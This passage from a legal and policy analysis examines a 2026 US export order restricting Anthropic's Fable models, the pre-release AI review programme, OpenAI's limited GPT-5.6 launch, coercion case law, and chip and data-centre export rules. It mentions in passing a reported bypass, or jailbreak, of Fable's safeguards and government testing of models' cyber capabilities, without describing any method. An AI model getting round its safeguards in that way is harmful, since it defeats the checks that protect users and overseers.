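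Rasser notes that it is unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's claim. Sacks's statement that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is also hard to assess, because Anthropic denied that there was a serious flaw. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but he did not describe what officials had found about Fable.

The government's motive is uncertain too. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. His reaction shows hostility within the administration, but he ran a different department and did not sign the letter.

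### Is a reply from a model an export?

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable a question. A server in the United States runs the model and sends back the answer as text, but the model itself never leaves the country. Commerce required a licence for exporting or releasing the models, so its case depends on whether this exchange counts as an export or a release.

The government's argument is strongest for the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so giving the weights to a foreigner is probably a release of technology. Users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not the lawyer in Toronto.

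Rozenshtein suggests a second theory, based on the model's outputs. The export rules define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use items they cover. If Fable explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be controlled technology, and sending it to a foreign user would clearly release it. This could justify restrictions on some answers, but most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter was directed at the models, and that he never said which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

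Commerce could respond that nobody knows in advance which answers will be dangerous, so it has to control access to the whole model. As Rozenshtein explains, Commerce would then have to defend the ban as a precaution against inadequate safeguards, so the legal question would again depend on the disputed facts. BIS's past positions also count against this theory. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules do not cover.

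Distillation gives the government a better argument. A competitor can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the original's abilities without its weights. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this, so it could hardly dismiss the risk. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release if it lets a rival reproduce part of the technology.

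The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to compiled programs, or object code. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one. The analogy is less helpful for users abroad, because sending even a compiled program out of the country is an ordinary export, though Anthropic was not sending its users a program in any form.

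Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software, since Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. The essay considers this defence plausible, but combining it with the main one would be awkward, because Anthropic would have to argue both that it had published the model and that its users never received it.

Even if access is an export, Commerce still has to explain why it restricted everyone under section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a few named countries. The government's best answer is that the section also covers the risk of diversion, since a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Portugal and Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably verify nationality. But this reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any sensitive online product, and the list of countries would then serve little purpose. It also does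 not explain why Anthropic needed licences for its foreign employees, whose identities it knew.

BIS normally uses such letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that they usually concern sales to particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Section 4817, the other provision Commerce cited, is not limited to a few countries, but it provides for controls on technologies that agencies have identified through an interagency process with public notice. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review preceded this order and that none was required.

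Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", which he did not think was true of the Defense Department's earlier blacklisting. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which laws Commerce was using. The Harvard essay, written with the letter's citations available, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". These judgements are compatible because export law plausibly covers the weights and some dangerous answers, but does not clearly cover most of what the order stopped.

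A good legal argument was of limited use to Anthropic while the order was in force. Zvi guessed that the company would win if a judge reached the merits, but thought it would be mad to rely on that argument and keep Fable running. Doing so would have risked prosecution and probably ended any chance of a settlement.

### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first legal challenge on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is a US company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order threatened its survival. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion also said it could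 not recover ground lost in such a fast-moving field. Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026).

In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute that might authorize it. It cited the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials under the Berman Amendment, whose limit also appears to apply to the export-control statute.

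No judge ruled on any of this. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). Anthropic had responded to news of the suit by saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

The government can therefore use the same legal theory again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he sued partly because officials might do this to another company, such as OpenAI. In July, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

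### Scoring the order

Measured against the eight rule-of-law requirements, the order was close to arbitrary, even with allowance for an emergency.

| Requirement | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Doubtful | Export law may not cover access to a hosted model |
| Published standard | Mostly unmet | The regulation mentions "unacceptable risk" but gives no test for AI models |
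| Notice and hearing | Partly met | Officials talked to Anthropic before and after the order, but the company says they showed it little evidence |
| Written reasons | Not met | Lutnick named a risk but gave no supporting facts |
| Independently checked evidence | Not met | No outside body is known to have checked the evidence |
| Equal treatment | Not shown | Commerce published no comparison with rival models |
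| Proportion and time limit | Mostly unmet | The order covered all foreigners and had no expiry date, though it lasted only 18 days |
| Court review | Untested | Legion could sue, but the order ended before a ruling |

Anthropic did best on the hearing. An emergency can justify a late one, and the company was meeting with officials within days.

News Times reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, but the Miami Herald reports that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere deploying the models. He seems to have named the type of danger the regulation requires without giving any facts to show that the danger existed. That falls short of even the brief statement an emergency order needs.

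The lack of written reasons also left it unclear what would end the restriction. According to Transformer, one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not do that itself. Sacks said that the company only had to fix the bypass, which it could work on. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

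As for the evidence, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. Its staff may well have the necessary expertise, but the centre is not an independent check. It is part of the Commerce Department, and Rasser notes that its leaders serve at the pleasure of the Commerce Secretary, who signed the order.

Equal treatment is harder to judge. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners on 26 June, so officials also had some control over Anthropic's main rival. Fable may also have been more dangerous than GPT-5.5 overall, even if both could find the flaws in Amazon's demonstration. The House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard and requested the results.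 Showing either favouritism or fair treatment would require such a comparison.

The order's scope is difficult to defend even on the government's account of the danger. The reported bypass affected Fable's safeguards, but Commerce also cut off Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations, some of which were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Commerce separated the two products in a single letter on 26 June and could have exempted those organisations from the start, which weakens any argument that a control on one product had to cover both because they shared an underlying model.

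## When does voluntary review of AI models become licensing?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The order set up a programme through which AI developers could show their most capable models to the government before releasing them. Trump called the programme voluntary and said it did not create a mandatory licence. Critics argue that it became a licensing system because developers that have seen what happened to Anthropic cannot safely refuse to take part.

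### What the order provides

Trump gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to build the programme, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The programme starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

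A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building qualifies, but it cannot look up the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may therefore not know in advance whether the programme covers them. The public could not comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Companies can decline to join the programme, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

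The developer of a covered model gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Trump says this early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, he mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

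The 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, not until its public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that Trump did not define "trusted partner", limit how long the partners' early access lasts or say when anyone else may use the model. A developer and the government could therefore restrict a model to these partners indefinitely.

*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) says it is unclear what happens if officials are still testing on day 30, or if they and the developer disagree about a flaw. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center also reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the testing, has lost a third of its staff.

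The disclaimer in section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This is narrower than a promise that the government will not license models, because it only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. It also states that the order gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer could not go to court merely because officials had exceeded the 30 days.

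Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the programme mandatory, because he cited no statute authorising that. If that is right, the programme is lawful only as long as developers are really free to refuse.

### A launch at the government's request

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tested that freedom before the programme was finished. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. It showed officials the model and its launch plans beforehand, and at their request it began with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's notice of the limited release, along with a post in which Sam Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green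 light for a broad launch.

OpenAI's notice doesn't make clear who chose the partners, since a company can share a list with officials without asking them to approve it. Altman's complaint that the government was "picking the customers" suggests that officials helped choose them. There was no published standard for choosing partners, and the framework that might have contained one was still more than a month away.

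An administration official said in early August that the framework was complete. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In mid-October it was still unpublished, and the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

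### The suit for the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that officials are choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion had sued over the June export order, filed a declaration in support.

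Protect Democracy asked for a court order by the end of September requiring the agencies to release the unclassified records. A White House spokesperson replied that the government would not "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

On 30 October, the government said that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide. The government now claims the national security exemption, among others, for the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. This seems to conflict with the spokesperson's remark, unless only other parts of the programme were unclassified. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny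 had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

The index describes 28 of the records as messages to AI developers that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access", in Bot Mutiny's words. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Developers apparently propose customers, and officials reply with the ones they accept. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing customers five weeks before they had a framework and were still clearing them after GPT-5.6's general release. The index does not name the models, and some of the early messages may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5.

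Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the programme's legal authority. The government pointed to a draft executive order of 24 May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers, and withheld it as privileged. That draft predates the order Trump signed, and the government has not identified any later document explaining what entitles officials to approve a developer's customers.

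### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It deals mainly with how companies supervise themselves, and its published commitments do not include waiting for permission to release a model. Officials and the companies set dates for some of the commitments at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

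Outside auditors could supply some of the independent checking that the June export order lacked. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, suggested in October that auditors report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This arrangement would still leave nobody to check officials' own claims about a model, because the auditors would review only the companies.

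The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no one has said which agency judges whether companies keep such commitments, or what counts as breaking them. This vagueness matters much more if officials can respond to a supposed breach with an export control than if the only penalty is embarrassment.

### When a request counts as coercion

US courts have long dealt with officials who ask for something they could not lawfully order. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to discourage the sale of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of those books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done.

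The state argued that it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The Court wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", so a distributor that stopped selling the books had not acted voluntarily. The Court did not rule out officials consulting a business privately when they genuinely want to help it comply with the law.

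In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun advocacy, and of offering one insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not punish or suppress speech through statements that a reasonable listener would understand as a threat of government action.

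Judges tell persuasion from a threat by looking at the whole context, including the official's wording and tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat and whether she mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. Even a plaintiff who proves there was a threat may not be compensated. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages.

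### Was the GPT-5.6 request coercive?

The context supports a claim of coercion. Commerce could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic two weeks earlier, and Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI limited its launch. OpenAI did not need an explicit threat to see the risk. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says it is "certain" that the company took note of Anthropic's treatment. It very probably did, but that does not show that it agreed out of fear.

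The other factors are weaker. No public account describes an official threatening OpenAI, and the company described the request as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. Altman's post shows that he disliked the result, but he might have agreed for reasons other than fear, such as finding the security concern reasonable or wanting to stay on good terms with a large customer.

The government could also say that it wanted to delay a hacking tool, not to suppress speech. The Cato Institute argues that developing and using AI involves a great deal of protected expression. That seems right about many uses of a chatbot, but a delay for cybersecurity reasons does not necessarily target any of them. The rule in *Vullo* could help OpenAI only if a court first found that limiting a model's release restricts speech.

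Someone would also have to sue. OpenAI got its broad launch within two weeks and had little reason to do so. In *Bantam Books*, publishers sued over letters the commission had sent to their distributors, so a customer excluded from GPT-5.6 might have tried a similar suit. Since *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), such third parties have had to show that official pressure, rather than the company's own judgement, probably caused their loss. That is usually difficult, but here OpenAI had publicly said that it limited the launch at the government's request.

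### What Emil Michael said

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closer to an open threat in October. In an interview, he reportedly promised to use export controls against companies that resist (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Michael is also a vice chair of the White House task force, where he is responsible for the government's relationship with AI developers.

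In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that interviewers asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. Michael said they were, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Stan paraphrases these remarks, and Michael's quoted words are milder. He said "I think you can count on this administration, this president to act with urgency" if there is a real issue.

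Michael also said that the government took less than two hours to impose export controls on Anthropic after the company refused to withdraw a jailbroken model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official had given a similar explanation in June, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to security concerns. Commerce's letter instead cited a risk from foreign military intelligence. The explanations are compatible, because keeping a flawed model online also leaves the risk in place. But if officials acted mainly because Anthropic refused, they used export controls to penalize it for not cooperating, and other developers have reason to expect the same penalty if they refuse later requests.

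Michael's remarks alone probably do not amount to coercion. He was answering a journalist's question, he does not run export control, and he made no specific demand of any company. The remarks would become important evidence if his task force later asked a developer to delay a model. They cannot explain why OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, because he made them almost four months afterwards.

### Is it licensing in practice?

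No law requires developers to go through the programme before releasing a model, so it is not a licensing system in the ordinary sense. Critics say it has become one in practice. The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the export order, GPT-5.6's limited launch and its later clearance together did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post apparently by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, calls the result "de facto involuntary licensing". It objects most sharply that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

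A voluntary review works like a licence only if developers wait for approval and face a penalty for releasing a model without it. OpenAI did wait for approval. The evidence of a penalty is less direct, because the only developer that officials have restricted in this way, Anthropic, had cooperated with them before its launch, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). No developer is known to have skipped the review of a covered model, so nobody knows how officials would respond if one did.

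It is therefore fair to describe GPT-5.6's launch as de facto licensing. That description is plausible but unproven for the programme since then. The records of cleared customers are some evidence of licensing, but they do not show whether a developer could have ignored the government's answer. The government could weaken the case for calling the programme licensing by publishing the framework or naming a developer that declined to take part and suffered no consequences.

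The largest developers may well consent to the programme, as its defenders can point out, but they cannot consent on behalf of smaller developers, or of businesses that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and were not on the list. Just Security suggests that leading companies gain from a process that marks them as trusted and leaves smaller rivals to catch up. It also quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

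Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the rest of the programme, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. It points out that export rules have for decades stated publicly what encryption strength or chip performance triggers a control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, so a public threshold for AI would be cruder. Even so, officials can protect the tests without hiding their deadlines or their criteria for choosing trusted partners.

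The best argument for the programme is that early access helps defenders. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, a head start of a few weeks may let the hospital fix them before criminals can use the model to find them. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) praises the "early look" the government gets at security risks. This is a good reason to delay some releases and to give certain users access first. It is also a reason to make the review compulsory, since the developer most likely to refuse a voluntary one may be the least careful. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test and possibly license advanced models.

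## How do governments use discretion over chips and data centres?

A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model and a lot of electricity to run them, so a government can hold back AI by restricting either, without issuing any order about a model. Export law also applies more clearly to chips, because a shipment of chips to Singapore is plainly an export, whereas people can argue about whether a chatbot's reply is one. BIS has published detailed rules on AI chips since October 2022, with thresholds that an engineer can check. Yet US policy on chips changed direction repeatedly between January 2025 and November 2026, and officials kept considerable discretion even under the published rules.

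### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Australia, could buy chips almost without restriction. Most other countries faced import caps. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could not import any.

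BIS would presume approval for chip exports to many countries, up to a cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Small buyers could get chips with up to 26.9 million in total processing performance a year without a licence. Companies that met security and reporting requirements could become "validated end users" and build data centres abroad without a licence for each one. Those with worldwide permission would have to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

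A buyer could therefore work out in advance much of how the rules would treat it. But the officials who drew up the tiers knew which countries they were favouring, and they left Poland and Israel, for example, out of the top tier. Hayek thought that officials who know whom their rules will favour have to take sides. A country could also get a higher cap by reaching an understanding with the US government.

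The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Most companies had been due to start complying that month, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS at first said only that it would not enforce the rule, and did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

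In the meantime, an exporter that exceeded a cap was breaking the rule and relying on BIS not to enforce it. Davis counted a decision not to act as an exercise of discretion, and this one applied to a worldwide licensing system. Officials had stopped enforcing the system with an announcement, and companies had no firm assurance that officials would not resume enforcement.

### Two decisions about chips for China

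Nvidia developed slower chips, including the H20, so that it could keep selling to China under the published performance limits. In spring 2025, the Commerce Department told the company it would need a licence for the H20 too, according to Capacity's *Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia warned of $5.5 billion in write-offs after the government tightened its limits on sales to China, the Slovak magazine Trend reports in *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. The government later reversed its decision on the H20. The chip's specifications had not changed, so Nvidia could not have predicted either decision from them.

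BIS handled the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, by publishing a rule. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. It then moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

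- the sale will not delay any order from a US customer
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users
- an independent US laboratory will test the chips before export.

The laboratory test is a rare example of independently checked evidence in export control, because the laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. But the test only confirms how fast the chips are. BIS and the other reviewing agencies still judge for themselves the harder question of whether the buyer is dangerous.

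An exporter that meets every condition can still be refused a licence, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then considers the application on its merits. The rule contains no test for that final decision, and BIS describes the policy as "discretionary". BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, so officials would make this judgement often.

The new policy also treats the same buyer differently depending on where the chips will go. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review of an application for H200s in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes it will deny the application if the chips are for the company's own data centre in Malaysia.

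### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened controls on sales to China.

BIS released its rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that more than 12 million TPP will go to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

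The threshold is easier to grasp as a number of chips. Nvidia's published peak for the SXM version of its H100 chip is about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, leaving out a shortcut for data that contains many zeros, which BIS does not count. Multiplying this speed by the bit length gives the chip's TPP:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

So a data centre could provide a Chinese company with up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch of about 750 chips.

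WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. That allowance was about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is a little unfair. The older figure limited what a buyer could import in a year, while the new threshold counts only computing power that goes to restricted companies, so a data centre with 100,000 chips and no such customers stays under it.

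The threshold is precise, but to apply it a supplier needs to know who is using a data centre's chips and on whose behalf. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, which is below the threshold. It also rents 100 to a laboratory in Singapore that is training a model for the same Chinese company. BIS counts the laboratory's chips towards the Chinese company's total, which brings it to 800, so the supplier needs a licence. BIS also adds together the chips in linked data centres that operate as one, so the owner cannot avoid the threshold by splitting them between two sites.

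A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking a data centre about its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The restriction also applies after delivery, so a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer two years later needs permission then, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

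### Five countries and an American exemption

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than most to reach prohibited users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the other law firms' summaries list only these five countries.

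Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait for a decision.

This difference is defensible, because BIS can investigate and punish an American parent company far more easily than a foreign one, and the monthly reports show where the chips went. But an American owner can also rent chips to a Chinese customer. BIS seems to recognise this, since its worldwide remote-access control has no exception for data centres run by American companies, as WilmerHale notes. A narrower exemption could have depended on companies showing how well they screen their customers, which a Malaysian company could also do.

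When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers US security and foreign policy, the strength of that country's export controls and how well its government cooperates with BIS. A Malaysian company can improve its own security, but its licence depends partly on its government's cooperation, which it can do little to influence.

### Where BIS still chooses

The table separates the questions that the November rule answers from those that it leaves to officials.

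| Question | Fixed in the rule | Left to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence for remote access? | Suppliers who know that more than 12 million TPP will go to restricted companies | Whether to require a licence from someone else by letter |
| Who will get one? | No test | Case-by-case review |
| Which destinations need a licence? | Five named countries | Whether to add more |
| Who is exempt there? | Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent, with monthly reports | Nothing significant |
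| What happens to existing remote services? | The data centre must have a licence within 90 days | When to answer the application |

A company can thus calculate exactly whether it needs a licence, but it has no comparable way to predict whether it will get one, because the rule leaves approval largely to BIS's discretion. Case-by-case review is still better for applicants than a presumption of denial, and it lets BIS approve harmless projects that a flat ban would have stopped.

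Data centres that already provide this much computing power to restricted companies have a 90-day transition period, ending about 17 February 2027, in which to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and the 30-day target for licence decisions is not binding. If BIS takes four months, a data centre that applied promptly would have to cut off its customer even though no official had refused its application.

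The exemption for recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is unclear for a different reason. The regulation excludes computing power used only for such systems if the supplier files a report. But Katten points out that BIS, in its introduction to the rule, says operators of these systems will need a licence after 90 days. Until BIS resolves the conflict, companies that use the exemption depend on officials to interpret it in their favour.

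BIS also now maintains that a control from October 2023 always covered some rented chips, for example where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. The control required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS wants companies that broke it to report themselves. The wording can be read this way, since someone can buy a chip for a customer who never touches it. But the claim is surprising, because the control did not expressly mention remote use and BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside the export rules. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new power to control such services.

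Fuller's requirement that laws apply only to future acts matters here because a company could not plan around a reading that BIS spelled out three years later. BIS could reduce the unfairness by not penalising those who had relied on its published advice, but that decision would also be discretionary.

### Why officials want room to choose

The government's best evidence for tighter control concerns diversion, in which chips sold to one buyer are used by another. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. According to the government, Commerce began looking into the company in 2024 over suspected diversion, and the Justice Department later took the lead. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The case is unproven, but it illustrates why BIS asks who a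 data centre's customers are as well as where the chips are shipped.

Rented computing power is an even stronger reason for the November rule. If the controls are meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, it matters little whether the chips are in Shanghai or across the border. Controlling only sales would mostly move the data centres out of China. This argument supports a rule that covers renting, but a government could write that rule with fixed criteria for granting licences.

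Bargaining leverage is the reason that really calls for discretion. Officials can't bargain with a licence that a country gets automatically, so a licence is more useful in a negotiation if nobody knows beforehand whether they will grant it. Jenner & Block predicted in 2025 that the administration might use chip restrictions as leverage in trade and other negotiations. Commerce has warned that its response to countries that tolerate evasion may include import restrictions.

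Export law allows officials to pursue foreign policy aims, so leverage is not necessarily an improper purpose. But it weakens the connection between a decision and the danger a particular buyer poses. A Thai university could lose its chips because of an unrelated dispute. Leverage also makes it easier to make a licence conditional on payments or other terms that have nothing to do with security.

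It is also unclear who exercises this discretion. BIS announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. An applicant could satisfy the agency that handles its application without knowing what the officials behind the rule wanted.

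### What reversals cost

Sudden policy changes cost companies money even if each new policy is sensible. Nvidia's expected write-offs are the clearest example, although the figure comes from the company itself. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, also blamed export controls for a fall in its share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, and said they had pushed China to invest in its own chips. He had an obvious interest in making that argument, and a fall in market share does not show that the controls failed, since they were meant to reduce China's supply of American chips.

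Government discretion also does less visible harm to companies that have to plan years ahead. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a delayed licence can hold up a data centre, prevent it from serving a major customer and reduce the value of the collateral. Lenders that cannot estimate this risk will probably charge more or lend elsewhere. Any company that had prepared to become a validated data-centre user under the Diffusion Rule lost that option when BIS abolished the programme.

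Allies face similar uncertainty. Israel was outside the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, and its position did not improve much when BIS replaced the rule. Holland & Knight explains that Israeli chip designers cannot become "authorized" designers under the November rule, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Seven Republican senators argued in 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would drive other countries to cheap Chinese substitutes. The same objection applies to the new requirements for Southeast Asia, though it will take time to see whether buyers there switch.

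A new administration is entitled to change policy, and legal safeguards can't prevent all the disruption this causes, but how it makes the change still matters. In November, BIS published its new thresholds, allowed shipments already in transit to be completed under the old rules by 21 December, and invited comments until 19 January 2027.

### The Texas pause

Data centres also need electricity, which gives state officials their own power over compute. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit all data centres seeking a grid connection. No more data centres could connect until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that Abbott wanted to know about each project's finances, owners, power and water use,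 and efforts to protect its neighbours.

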